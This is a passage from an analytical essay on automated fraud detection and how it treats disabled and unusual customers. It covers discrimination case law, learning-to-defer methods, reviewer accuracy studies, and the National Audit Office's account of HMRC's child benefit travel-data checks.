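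A firm must also pursue its legitimate aim by proportionate means. In *Akerman-Livingstone v Aster Communities* (2015), a housing case under section 15, the UK Supreme Court asked whether the aim was important enough, and whether the measure served it, went further than necessary, or did the disabled person harm that outweighed the benefit. This is more demanding than the test in *Ruskai*, because a less harmful measure that works as well will usually defeat the firm's case. A bank that freezes an account when a phone call would have settled the matter would struggle to justify the freeze.

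The expected-cost rule supports the same conclusion. A customer who would go without medicine if refused loses far more than most customers do, so the firm needs stronger evidence before refusing her. A limit that suits the average customer is too strict for her, and an adjustment corrects it.

The last common defence is that the requested change would defeat the control, and sometimes it would. Susan Smith's lawyers asked the pharmacies to stop requiring medical records, to keep pharmacists from using their discretion and to fill every legitimate prescription as written. Those changes would also have helped people with forged prescriptions, and Judge Breyer pointed out that they ignored the pharmacies' liability for dispensing too many opioids. Ruskai's request that officers accept her medical papers failed for a similar reason, because medical letters are easy to fake.

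The review process in *Fuog* would leave the control in place. A patient would still have to prove that her prescription is genuine, but the way she proves it would change. If a pharmacist calls a phone number the patient provides, an accomplice may answer, so the pharmacist should look up the doctor's number independently. PreCheck checks people before they reach the front of the queue. A pharmacy could do the same for a patient on a stable high dose by verifying her prescription once and recording the result, so that she doesn't have to prove it again every month.

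### The US dispute over disparate impact

In Britain, section 19 expressly allows customers to sue over a neutral rule's effects. The law is less settled in the United States, where the dispute centres on section 504. As Judge Smith summarised it in 2022, the Second, Seventh, Ninth and Tenth Circuits allowed at least some disparate-impact claims, while in 2019 the Sixth Circuit became the first to reject them. He assumed that his own circuit would side with the majority, because neither party had argued the point.

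The Supreme Court nearly settled the matter in another case against CVS. Patients with HIV had complained that their health plans made them get specialty drugs by mail instead of from a pharmacist they knew, and in 2020 the Ninth Circuit let them pursue a claim that this denied them meaningful access. CVS appealed. In *CVS Pharmacy, Inc. v. Doe*, the ACLU argued that a ruling for the company would "eviscerate most disability rights litigation", because discrimination against disabled people usually comes from thoughtlessness rather than hostility. The ACLU urged both sides to drop the case. They reached an agreement before the hearing set for December 2021, as Henry reported for the American Medical Association in *Case resolved before high-court hearing on mail-order Rx mandates*.

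The patients' suit then continued in the lower court, where a judge narrowed it in April 2024 but didn't dismiss it (Elletson, *CVS Narrows But Can't End HIV Patients' Disability Bias Suit*, 2024). In June 2025 Judge Edward Chen refused to let the patients sue as a class. Bloomberg Law's *CVS Mail-Order Drug Bias Suit by HIV Patients Denied Class Nod* (2025) explains that the patients hadn't shown that the class shared the same injuries. For example, some had received counselling they were happy with, and others had never wanted any. Later that month the patients asked the Ninth Circuit for permission to appeal (Mansfield, *Plaintiffs/Petitioners' Petition to Appeal Pursuant to Fed. R. Civ. P. 23(f)*, 2025).

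That refusal matters for fraud detectors because disabled people, as Treviranus points out, differ from one another. Their differences make it hard for a model to recognise them and also make it hard for them to sue together. A detector may flag one customer for her screen reader, another for his prescriptions and a third for a carer who logs in on her behalf. Each may have to bring a separate case over a loss too small to interest a lawyer.

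In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled for a pupil with epilepsy in *A.J.T. v. Osseo Area Schools*, holding that schoolchildren don't have to meet a higher standard of proof than other disabled people. The ruling did not resolve the split over disparate impact. Two months earlier, President Trump had told federal agencies to give disparate-impact claims low priority. That reduces government enforcement but does not stop private suits.

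Even if the Supreme Court sided with the Sixth Circuit on section 504, some claims against banks and pharmacies would survive under Title III. It forbids eligibility criteria that "screen out or tend to screen out" disabled people, unless the firm can show that the criteria are necessary, and it requires reasonable changes to policies. But a private customer who sues under Title III can win only a court order, not damages. She can win damages under section 504 and the Affordable Care Act, but not for emotional distress, which the Supreme Court excluded in *Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller* (2022). An innocent customer whom a firm has treated as a criminal may have few other losses that a court can compensate.

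### Claims about automated systems since 2024

Courts seem not to have ruled yet on whether an automated fraud score, security flag or exam monitor discriminated against a disabled person. This is probably partly because damages are low, class actions are hard to bring and the systems are secret. The closest recent cases involve other kinds of decisions or discrimination.

DoRaleigh's *Lawsuit Claims AI Hiring Tools Discriminate Against Disabled Job Applicants* (2026) reports a federal suit alleging that Workday's AI recruitment tools, which it supplies to employers, can screen out qualified disabled applicants. This allegation is about hiring, so it is little evidence of whether fraud detectors do the same.

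A British settlement is closer in its facts, although it concerned race. Uber Eats removed Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier, from its app after its automated checks repeatedly failed to match his selfies to his photo on file. He brought a claim under the Equality Act with support from the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the public body that enforces the Act, and received a payment in 2024. Because the case settled, no tribunal decided whether the checks had discriminated. A disabled courier whose face had changed after surgery or a stroke could bring a similar claim, and under section 15 she would not have to show how the software treats anyone else.

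Many innocent outliers have no claim under disability law, because their unusual behaviour has nothing to do with a disability. Examples are a night worker who pays her bills at 4 a.m. and a traveller with an odd itinerary. Zuiderveen Borgesius warns that discrimination law protects people with listed characteristics, so a system that sorts customers into new groups may treat them unfairly without breaking that law. These customers have to rely on other protections, such as the rules on automated decisions and appeals, or on the firm's willingness to have a person review the case.

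## When the system should hand a case to a person

The value of a firm's promise to give an unusual customer a human review depends on which cases go to reviewers and what the reviewers can do with them. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of how public bodies check their AI systems, notes that human oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, as well as on how competent the reviewers are.

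Deferral means that the system leaves a case undecided and a person decides it. It differs from abstention, in which the system gives no answer and nobody else has to give one, so a payment it can't score may go through. It also differs from routine sign-off, in which the system has already chosen and a person approves the choice, often after a glance. If the reviewer does nothing, a freeze goes ahead under sign-off, while a deferred case waits, which can also hurt the customer if their money is held in the meantime. DWP's model for Universal Credit advances defers, because staff decide every request it refers to them.

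### From the reject option to learning to defer

The basic rule for deferral comes from pattern recognition. C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) analyses machines that can reject a case instead of classifying it. If a mistake in either direction costs £500 and a review costs £10, the machine should refer the case to a person whenever its likelier answer has less than a 98% chance of being right, because the expected cost of a mistake is then more than £10.

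This reject option does not account for how accurate the reviewer is. It sends the reviewer every case the model is unsure about, even if the reviewer would do no better, and keeps every case the model is confident about, even if a specialist would do better. *Predict Responsibly* (2018), by David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel, makes this criticism and proposes learning to defer, in which the system also learns from past decisions how well the reviewer handles each kind of case. If a pharmacy's model has an 85% chance of being right about a large opioid prescription and a pharmacist who works with pain patients has a 97% chance, the pharmacist should get the case. If the model has a 60% chance of being right about an odd late-night payment and the analyst on duty has a 55% chance, a review would waste money and make the decision slightly worse.

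Some later methods train the fraud model and the deferral rule together, so that the fraud model specialises in the cases it will keep. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* that if reviewers are unavailable, the fraud model has to decide the cases on which it performs worst. Those cases would probably include innocent customers with rare habits.

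### Release, review or freeze

In the earlier example, a missed fraud costs £500 and a wrongful freeze costs £2,000. If p is the probability of fraud, releasing the customer has an expected cost of £500 × p, and freezing the account has an expected cost of £2,000 × (1 − p). If a review costs £10 and the reviewer is always right, a review is cheaper than releasing when p is above 10 / 500, or 2%, and cheaper than freezing when p is below 99.5%. On these figures, the bank should automate only the near-certain cases.

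Real reviewers make mistakes. Suppose this one errs 10% of the time either way, so that she releases one fraudster in ten and freezes one innocent customer in ten. The expected cost of a review is then

10 + 0.1 × 500p + 0.1 × 2,000 × (1 − p) = 210 − 150p

That costs less than both releasing and freezing only when p is between 210 / 650, or about 32%, and 1,790 / 1,850, or about 97%. Below that range, releasing costs less, and above it, freezing costs less.

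| Probability of fraud | Release | Freeze | Perfect reviewer | Reviewer with 10% errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | £5 | £1,980 | £10 | £208.50 |
| 5% | £25 | £1,900 | £10 | £202.50 |
| 30% | £150 | £1,400 | £10 | £165 |
| 60% | £300 | £800 | £10 | £120 |
| 90% | £450 | £200 | £10 | £75 |
| 99% | £495 | £20 | £10 | £61.50 |

Reviewing low-scoring customers can do more harm than releasing them, although firms tend to treat a review as the safe choice. For example, if 1,000 customers each have a 5% chance of fraud, releasing them all lets through 50 frauds, which cost £25,000. Reviewing them all saves £22,500 by stopping 45 of those frauds, but it also freezes the accounts of 95 innocent customers, at a cost of £190,000.

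A flat 10% error rate is a harsh assumption, since a reviewer probably makes fewer mistakes on cases that look harmless. But at a 5% chance of fraud, a reviewer who still missed one fraudster in ten would be worth using only if she wrongly froze fewer than about one innocent customer in 150.

### Customers unlike the training data

These ranges assume calibrated scores. But calibration holds only on average across everyone with the same score, so the score can still be badly wrong for some of them. Suppose that 1,000 customers score 99.6% and 996 of them are fraudsters, so the score is perfectly calibrated. Suppose also that the other four are patients whose rare treatment produces an odd payment record, and that nobody with that treatment ever commits fraud. Their true probability of fraud is zero, but the bank freezes all four accounts automatically because their score is above 99.5%. The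 reject option doesn't help them, because it sends only cases with middling scores to a person.

Models can give extreme scores to people unlike anyone in their training data. Many fraud models consist of decision trees, which sort cases by cut-off values. If the largest dose in the training data was 200 units, a tree gives a patient on 400 the same score as a patient on 200, all else being equal. Some neural networks behave worse. Matthias Hein, Maksym Andriushchenko and Julian Bitterwolf proved in 2019 that a common type can become almost certain about inputs very far from its training data.

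Scores also go out of date. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) proves that past results alone can't guarantee today's error rate, because fraud may have changed since the last confirmed cases. A firm has to assume some limit on how fast fraud changes. Deng proposes automating an action only where recent random checks support it and leaving everything else to reviewers. In tests on past data, this rule allowed automatic approval of 84.4% of payments in an online-shopping dataset and 67.4% in a European card dataset. It never allowed automatic blocking in either, even under the fairly loose requirement that at most 5% of blocked payments be legitimate. It did allow some automatic blocking in a set of cryptocurrency transactions.

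Those percentages assume that the risk hasn't changed since the checks. When Deng allowed for the risk rising each period by 2.5% of the permitted level, automatic approval fell to 5.4% in both payment datasets. Pande and Zeng (2026), in *Selection-Aware Certification of Client-Constrained Fraud Rule Portfolios Under Synthetic Distribution Shift*, found that fraud rules can miss their target even when the data source stays the same. They chose sets of rules that met a target, such as 75% precision, on 1,500 synthetic records. On fresh data, the chosen sets missed the target about 21% of the time, compared with 4.5% when they used 150,000 records. A much stricter test prevented these failures, but with 1,500 records it approved a set of rules in only 61% of cases. For most rare conditions, a bank would have fewer than 1,500 records.

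When a customer's score calls for a freeze but she is unlike the training data, a person should decide. Referring every customer who is unlike the training data would send people to fallible reviewers merely for being unusual. If the bank can't trust a customer's score, it has to rely on the base rate. At a base rate of 0.1%, releasing her has an expected cost of 50p and a review costs £10, so the bank should release her. New kinds of fraud also look unfamiliar, so the bank should check a random sample of unfamiliar cases. If more than 2% of the sample turned out to be fraud, reviewing all unfamiliar cases could be worthwhile, given a very good reviewer.

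### FiFAR and DeCCaF

Learning to defer requires records of how individual reviewers decided, and hardly any such records are public for fraud. Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023), most of whom worked at the fraud detection company Feedzai, therefore simulated 50 analysts in *FiFAR*. They used a public dataset of one million synthetic bank account applications, modelled on real ones, and created four types of analyst: a standard type, one heavily swayed by the model's score, one that relies on only a few details, and one more likely to reject older applicants wrongly.

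The researchers tested teams under 300 combinations of batch size, workload, absence and team membership. In the simplest arrangement, the system refused the top 5% of applications automatically, gave the next ones to analysts at random until everyone's quota was full, and accepted the rest. With a mixed team, this cut the total cost of errors by about 18% compared with the model alone. The researchers then tried to predict each analyst's mistakes and assign cases accordingly. This did worse than random assignment for mixed teams, possibly because the training data contained too few frauds to learn from. It mostly did better than random assignment when all the analysts were of a single, more predictable type.

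Human review did not make the system fairer to older applicants. The model alone wrongly rejected people aged 50 and over about three times as often as younger people, and randomly assigning cases to analysts widened the gap slightly. This result follows from the study's design, which made the standard analysts as unfair as the model on average. Real reviewers might be more or less fair, but a firm can't assume that they will remove a model's bias.

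DeCCaF, the method in the 2024 paper, improved on this attempt. It starts from alerts that an ordinary fraud model has raised and works in three steps:

1. A second fraud model estimates the probability that each flagged application is fraudulent.
2. Another model estimates, for every analyst and every case, the probability that this analyst would decide it correctly. It learns from past alerts, and needs only one analyst's decision on each.
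3. A solver takes a batch, such as a day's alerts, and finds the allocation with the highest total probability of correct decisions, without exceeding anyone's quota.

The solver considers the whole batch because the best choice for one case can leave a worse choice for another. Suppose Anna has a 95% chance of being right about case A and a 90% chance on case B, while Ben has 90% on A and 60% on B, and each can take one case. Anna is the better judge of A, but giving it to her leaves B to Ben, and they would get an average of 1.55 cases right. Giving A to Ben and B to Anna raises the average to 1.80. The method gives more serious mistakes more weight when it trains both models.

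Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF with teams of nine simulated analysts in six scenarios, which combined two alert rates with three cost ratios. It reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average and significantly outperformed the main rival method in five of the six scenarios. Compared with random assignment, it reduced the cost by about 1% to 19%.

These savings depend on how the researchers built the simulated analysts. Each one starts from the correct answer and then gets it wrong with a probability that depends on the application and the model's score. The researchers therefore assume that people have information the model lacks, but a firm needs to find out whether its analysts do. The simulated analysts also don't get tired, learn from each other or phone the applicant. The researchers say that synthetic experts can't replace real data when a firm trains a working system.

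The costs also reflect the firm's point of view. In the three cost ratios, a missed fraud counts as roughly 3.5, 18 or 88 times as bad as a wrongful rejection, whereas in the example above a wrongful freeze is four times as bad as a missed fraud. In the middle scenario with fewer alerts, the simulated analysts rejected 28% of the innocent applicants they reviewed. A method that scores well under these cost ratios could still be bad for innocent customers.

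### Do reviewers correct the machine or follow it?

Reviewers can trust the system too much or too little. Automation bias is following a machine's advice despite available evidence that it is wrong. Algorithm aversion is ignoring the advice after seeing the machine make mistakes, even if it is usually right.

Two experiments tested this with the same three professional fraud analysts, who judged real orders from a large online shop. The shop's model approved 82.1% of orders automatically and refused 3.2%, and the analysts saw orders with scores in between. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) describes the earlier experiment, in which half of the orders shown were fraudulent. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes the later one, in which 15%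 were fraudulent, the real rate among such orders.

| | 2021, score hidden | 2021, score shown | 2022, score hidden | 2022, score shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orders judged | 200 | 200 | 500 | 500 |
| Decisions that were correct | 62% | 51% | 76.6% | 82.2% |
| Innocent orders refused | 15.7% | 19.6% | 18.7% | 12.0% |
| Frauds caught | 35.9% | 25.0% | 48.6% | 49.3% |
| Seconds per order | 59.5 | 44.6 | 79.2 | 51.3 |

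The score made the analysts faster both times, but their decisions got worse in 2021 and better in 2022. The 2022 figures are a better guide to ordinary work because the mix of orders was realistic and the samples were larger. But the analysts always worked without the score before they worked with it, so some of the improvement may come from practice.

Even with the score, the analysts refused 102 innocent orders and 74 of the roughly 150 fraudulent ones in every 1,000 they reviewed. If reviewers with these error rates handled cases where a wrongful freeze cost £2,000 and a missed fraud cost £500, a review would be the cheapest choice only when the probability of fraud was between about 51% and 87%.

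When reviewers could see the score, they made about a third fewer wrongful refusals, which would have spared 57 innocent customers per 1,000 reviews. Yet the researchers' measure of lost revenue hardly changed, because it counted a missed fraud as a loss of three times the order's value and a wrongful refusal as a loss of 0.8 times. A shop that looked only at that measure might not notice the improvement.

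Amarasinghe and colleagues also gave the analysts explanations listing the six details that had moved the score most. The explanations slowed them down without improving their decisions, and lists of random details worked about as well as genuine ones. The analysts felt surer of their decisions with the genuine explanations, so a reviewer's confidence is weak evidence that the decision is right.

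A glitch in a child-protection system gave a more direct test of whether people notice a machine's errors. Call workers at a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports to investigate. In 2016 the county gave them risk scores from 1 to 20, some of which were wrong because of the glitch. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it needed a supervisor's approval. Many of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, so the study doesn't prove that workers catch large errors. But the workers had heard the call and could look up the family's records, so they had some basis for disagreeing.

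Other studies give less clear results. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, reports that judges in one trial agreed with a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, while people in a laboratory study changed their predictions after seeing an algorithm's advice in only 7% of cases. The figures measure different things, because a judge who agrees with the tool may have reached the same decision alone. For the same reason, a firm can't tell whether its reviewers are following the flag by counting how often they agree with it.

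A better method compares people who see the advice with people who don't. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) did this for 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. Seeing the model's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right, and made no significant difference when it was wrong. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that helps people check whether a court may rule against somebody who hasn't responded to a lawsuit. Reviewers followed some wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and the gains from correct recommendations outweighed the losses from wrong ones.

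### Language models as reviewers

Firms are starting to give uncertain cases to language models. Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, tested one on 60 simulated payments with middling fraud scores, half of them fraudulent. The model, Llama 3.3 70B, could look up the payment, its score, the accounts involved and similar past cases, and then had to choose "fraud", "not fraud" or "escalate". It was right in 65.0% of cases, compared with 71.7% for a rule that treated every score of at least 0.5 as fraud.

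The language model cleared eight payments that the simple rule would have stopped. Two were innocent and six were fraudulent. It gave a coherent written reason each time and never escalated. It once cleared a large withdrawal because the payment resembled a known legitimate one, although nine accounts had sent money to the recipient. A firm should therefore measure how often such a reviewer is right instead of relying on the quality of its explanations.

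The test doesn't show that the language model would do harm in practice, though. The gap comes from only four cases out of 60, and Llama 3.3 is an old model. The test's even mix of fraudulent and innocent payments also favours the simple rule. Among payments with middling scores from a similar fraud model, only 184 of 103,165 were fraudulent. If the language model cleared the same shares of fraudulent and innocent payments there as in the test, then in 100,000 such payments it would release about 36 more frauds than the simple rule and clear roughly 6,700 more innocent customers. These estimates are very rough because they rest on six frauds and two innocent payments, but the trade could easily be a good one.

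*Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) compared language models with people advising investors on possible scams. The people held back warnings in 16% to 26% of high-risk cases, and the models almost never did. But the comparison concerns missed fraud, so it doesn't show how often either would accuse an honest seller.

### Queues and tired reviewers

The bank in the earlier example flags 10,790 of its million payments. A million payments is about a day's traffic for a large card company. At 51 seconds per flagged payment, reviewing them all in a day would take 22 people working seven hours each. At ten minutes each, which Amarasinghe and colleagues allow for a senior analyst's deeper check, it would take about 257 people. Most banks would review only some of the flagged payments.

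If the bank can review only some of them, it should choose those where a review saves the most. With the costs above and a perfect reviewer, that saving is £390 at an 80% chance of fraud, where releasing and freezing are equally bad. At 30% it is £140, and at 99% only £10. A queue sorted from the highest score down would spend the reviewers' time on people who are almost certainly fraudsters, and leave the machine to decide the doubtful cases. (Sorting by score is sensible in the system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe, because there the payments have already gone through and nothing else will happen to them without an investigator.)

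Long queues of false alarms also make reviewers less accurate. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Similarly, a 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. A tired reviewer who clears every case doesn't harm innocent customers, but she stops no fraud, and her managers may respond by letting the system freeze accounts on its own.

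Recent work on deferral has begun to include these limits. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models reviewers whose accuracy rises as they warm up and falls as they tire, and considers each reviewer's workload so far before assigning another case. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), a language model answers queries and learns when to pass them to busy experts, so the downside of a referral depends on how long the queue already is. The fatigue study used simulated reviewers, so nobody yet knows how much such a system would help a real fraud team.

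### Hiding the score

One possible way to keep reviewers from following the machine is to hide its score, as DWP does with Universal Credit advances. The two experiments with fraud analysts had conflicting results on whether this works. In the more realistic one, hiding the score led to more wrongful refusals. This may be because a middling score reminds an analyst that the order is probably genuine, which she may forget after a morning of suspicious cases. But analysts sent only 2.2% of orders to a senior colleague when they saw the score, compared with 5.9% when they didn't. The senior colleague may contact the customer, so showing the score also deprived some innocent people of their best chance to explain.

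*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) suggests showing reviewers a system's evidence without its verdict. In the study, people checked whether statements were true with help from an AI fact-checker, on items where the AI's confidence was low. Showing them the AI's verdict gave no overall gain, because it helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. Showing only the evidence the AI had found helped when it was right and did no harm when it was wrong. A bank could likewise show the reviewer the unusual payments and the account's history without the score. It could also tell her how many cases in her queue usually turn out to be innocent. This second idea is untested, but it would give her the base rate without singling out any customer.

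### Adding random cases

DWP's other precaution is to add random low-risk requests to the queue. Random cases also help with training. Investigators otherwise check only the riskiest payments, and Dal Pozzolo and colleagues warn that training on those findings biases the next model. Alves and colleagues also suggest giving each analyst some random cases, because a system that sends its hardest cases to its best analyst will otherwise make her error rate look worse than her colleagues'.

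Random checks take up reviewers' time, but they can also save it. In Deng's online-shopping data, checking 5% of payments at random left people reviewing 27.0% of all payments, because there was too little evidence to automate more. Checking 10% reduced the total to 23.2%, but checking 30% raised it to 37.6%, because the random checks then made up most of the work.

Ordinary reviews of unflagged cases can also find errors that a model can't detect. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated US food-benefit reviews that combined these ordinary reviews with reviews of AI flags. When the AI found only 60% of the errors it could detect, combined reviews brought 25 jurisdictions to their target error rate, compared with 17 for reviews of AI flags alone. When reviewers corrected only 60% of the real errors that the AI flagged, the figures were 24 and 17. The combined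 system was more vulnerable to reviewers' mistakes than to missed flags, because a flagged case got no second review.

But random checks expose more innocent people to reviewers' mistakes. If the reviewer with a 10% error rate could freeze accounts, she would freeze about 100 out of every 1,000 randomly chosen customers, even though nearly all of the 1,000 are innocent. The firm should therefore let random payments go through before checking them, and should not freeze anyone's account because of a random check without firm proof. Random cases also lower the share of fraud in the queue, and the experiment with hidden tools suggests that reviewers would then miss more of the fraud.

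### Facts the model lacked and the power to act on them

A reviewer who sees only what a well-calibrated model has already used will rarely improve on it. She may have knowledge the model lacks, for example that a hospital near the customer changes shifts at 4 a.m. But when a review is worth paying for, it is usually because she can find out something new by phoning the customer, reading a doctor's letter or asking an employer. The analysts in Jesus and colleagues' study and in Amarasinghe's, and the language model in Sharma's, all had to judge from information on file, and none was very accurate, whereas the hotline workers in Allegheny County had heard the call.

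New facts help only if the reviewer can act on them. Needing a supervisor's approval didn't stop the hotline workers from overriding wrong scores. It probably would stop some reviewers who have a daily quota, or who expect blame for a missed fraud but not for a wrongful freeze. A firm that wants reviewers to make real decisions has to give them enough time for a phone call and count wrongful freezes as mistakes, as it does missed frauds.

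Reviewers who can override the system may do so unevenly. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on bail decisions in which judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, which widened the racial gap in detention. So a firm should record every override with its reason and compare overrides between groups, as it would compare flags.

The clearance rate is a check on whether reviewers use their own judgment. Only 7.4% of the payments that the example bank flags are fraudulent, so careful reviewers should clear about 93 in every 100. If they clear only 60, at least 32 of the 40 payments they refuse are legitimate.

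## What to do with a flagged customer before the facts are known

A reviewer who phones a customer may wait hours or days for an answer, and the firm has to decide what to do with the customer's money in the meantime. It can do nothing, call the police, or take one of several steps in between. Moving to a more severe step is called escalation.

### The ladder of steps

| Step | Harm to an innocent customer | Can the firm undo it? | What the firm learns |
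| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log the flag and watch | None at first | Yes, by deleting the note | Whether the pattern recurs |
| Ask the customer | A few minutes, some worry | There is little to undo | Often enough to settle the case |
| Delay a payment for some hours | A late payment | Mostly | Her answer, and whether she cancels |
| Hold one payment until she explains | No use of that money for days or weeks | The money, yes | Her explanation and documents |
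| Freeze the whole account | Missed rent, food and wages | The money, but not the missed rent | Little more than a hold would show |
| Close the account | No account, and perhaps trouble opening another | Rarely in practice | Almost nothing, because contact ends |
| Report her to the police | Questioning, possibly arrest | No | Whatever the police find and pass on, often much later |

The steps lower in the table do more harm, but the firm learns most from those in the middle. A question or a short hold prompts an innocent customer to explain herself. After a closure, the firm rarely finds out whether it was right, which is the problem Tocker described with blocked users at Meta.

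A firm that expects to learn more soon should therefore prefer steps it can reverse. In the earlier example, releasing a £500 payment with a 30% chance of fraud had an expected cost of £150, and freezing the account had one of £1,400. Suppose the bank instead holds the payment for a day, which costs an innocent customer £20, and asks the customer about it. If the answer always showed whether the payment was fraudulent, the expected cost would be £14. If one customer in five gave no useful answer and the bank then released the payment, the expected cost would be £44.

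The order of the steps is only a rough guide to how much harm each one does. Holding one payment effectively freezes a customer's account if the payment is her wages for the month and she has no other account. A pharmacy that makes a patient on a high dose wait a day may hurt her more than a bank that freezes an account she hardly uses.

### Should the evidence rise with the severity?

A firm needs stronger evidence for a step that would do an innocent customer more harm. With £500 at risk, the expected-cost thresholds rose from 0.1% for a text message to 80% for a freeze, which supports this rule. The rule also makes the firm check what it has learned since the last step before taking the next one.

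The evidence a bank needs depends on the amount at risk as well as the severity of the step. For the same amount, a harsher step needs stronger evidence. But with £40,000 at risk, a 4.8% chance of fraud is enough to justify a freeze, so a bank can sometimes be right to treat one customer more harshly than another on weaker evidence. Closures and police reports involve blame, so they need strong evidence whatever the amount.

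A second problem is that a firm can escalate its response without learning anything except that the customer is slow to reply. It asks a question because of a flag, holds the money because she hasn't answered, and calls the police because she still hasn't. Silence is some evidence of fraud. Suppose that half of fraudsters and a tenth of innocent customers fail to reply within a week, a likelihood ratio of 5. For a payment with a 7.4% chance of fraud, silence then raises the chance to about 29%. That may justify holding the money a little longer, but it is far below the threshold for a freeze. The ratio is also an average, and silence is weaker evidence against customers who are in hospital, abroad or unable to read the letter, because they will often be silent even when innocent.

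Mild steps can also add up. The rule requires so little evidence for a text message that the bank could question the night worker every morning. The bank should keep a record of her answers and count the repeated inconvenience as part of the harm.

### The child benefit pilot

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families, who must generally live in the UK to qualify. A parent who claims for a newborn may have no further contact with HMRC until the child is 16, so payments can continue for years after a family emigrates. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, describes what happened when HMRC tried to identify families who had emigrated.

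The Home Office, the interior ministry, ran the detector, which compared claimants' details with airline passenger data and returned the names of people who seemed to have been out of the country for 12 weeks or more. Airlines supply the data before departure, so the data include passengers who never travelled. The Home Office warned HMRC that the data could not establish where someone lived and were only a starting point for enquiries.

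HMRC ran a pilot from March to December 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants, which produced 4,262 matches. Staff removed 79 for reasons such as a death or a government posting abroad, and another 527 because payroll tax records showed the claimant was still working in the UK. HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656, stopped the payments at once and asked the claimants to prove that they lived in the country.

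HMRC judged that 2,245 (61%) of the families whose payments it had suspended were ineligible. It estimated that the pilot had prevented £15 million of wrong payments and that the full scheme would save about £14 for every £1 spent. HMRC took the 61% as support for suspending payments immediately, but 1,411 eligible families had also lost their payments for a time. Some of the 2,245 may have been eligible too, because HMRC also ended payments to people who didn't reply.

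### The rollout

When HMRC began the wider rollout in August 2025, the experienced staff it had planned to use were not yet available, so it brought in temporary staff. It thought the payroll check was too difficult for them, so it moved the check to the end of the process, after payments had stopped. It also sent a 14-page form with 73 questions to anyone who had travelled to a country in the European Economic Area. The pilot's form had 14 questions. HMRC believes that most claimants in the rollout got the long form, which nobody had tested.

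The Home Office data now covered five years of travel instead of 12 months. HMRC hadn't planned this and noticed only after the rollout began. Some families came under suspicion for absences before the child in question was born. Other innocent claimants had cancelled a trip, or had flown out and come home by ferry or train. People in Northern Ireland often fly out of Belfast and return through Dublin and across the land border, which the data didn't cover.

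HMRC had opened about 2,000 enquiries by mid-September and gave claimants a month to reply. If it had waited for those replies, it would have had results from 2,000 families before stopping payments to the other 22,000. Instead it sped up, opening 5,240 enquiries in the week beginning 20 October. Calls from claimants rose from 141 in the week of 8 September to 3,205 in the week of 27 October, and HMRC had handled over 22,500 calls by February.

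The calls alerted HMRC to the problem around mid-October, although complaints about child benefit had not increased. A firm that monitors only complaints could miss a failure of this size. HMRC still opened about 9,800 enquiries, two-fifths of the total, in the two weeks from 13 October. It had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants by the time it stopped at the end of the month.

HMRC told the auditors that staff, not software, made every decision to suspend. That gave families little protection, because without the payroll check staff had little information to weigh against a travel match.

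### Counting the eligible families

The auditors' figures show how the cases stood in April 2026.

| | Pilot | Rollout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by payroll records | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Found eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Still open | 0 | 628 (3%) |

In the rollout, HMRC stopped payments to 14,156 claimants whom it later found eligible or cleared from payroll records, 59% of all those whose payments it stopped. It had estimated beforehand that fewer than 1% of child benefit recipients would be eligible people caught up in the checks, and that they would face a "small additional administrational burden". The 1% estimate was correct, since 14,156 is about 0.2% of 6.9 million recipients, but it didn't cover what share of the flagged claimants would be ineligible.

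In March 2026, about 13,700 claimants were counted as eligible, 9,600 as ineligible and 500 as open cases. The number of ineligible claimants has since fallen, probably because some asked HMRC to reconsider. Of the 628 cases open in April, HMRC had first judged 507 ineligible and then reopened them.

Earlier figures of 63% and 71% for the share of claimants "wrongly targeted" are out of date, probably because HMRC settled the eligible cases first. By the end of December it had closed 93% of the cases that proved eligible but only 10% of those that proved ineligible, so eligible claimants made up about 94% of closed cases. Their share fell to roughly 64% by the end of February, when HMRC had closed 86% of the ineligible cases, and to 61% by April. Any percentage calculated from the closed cases during the winter was too high.

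### What the pilot and rollout can show

The missing payroll check accounts for only 5,327 of the 14,156 wrongful suspensions. The other 8,829 families would have lost their payments even if HMRC had checked the payroll records first. The missing check also does not explain why the share of ineligible claimants fell from 54% in the pilot to 38% in the rollout, because the auditors counted the people cleared by payroll records in both totals.

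Something else must have changed. HMRC thinks the main cause was its decision, once the problems emerged, to let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents. That would have cleared some ineligible claimants as well as eligible ones. The five-year travel window is another plausible cause. Northern Ireland explains very little. Only about 800 of the claimants lived there, and even if all of them were eligible, excluding them would raise the ineligible share only from 38% to 39%.

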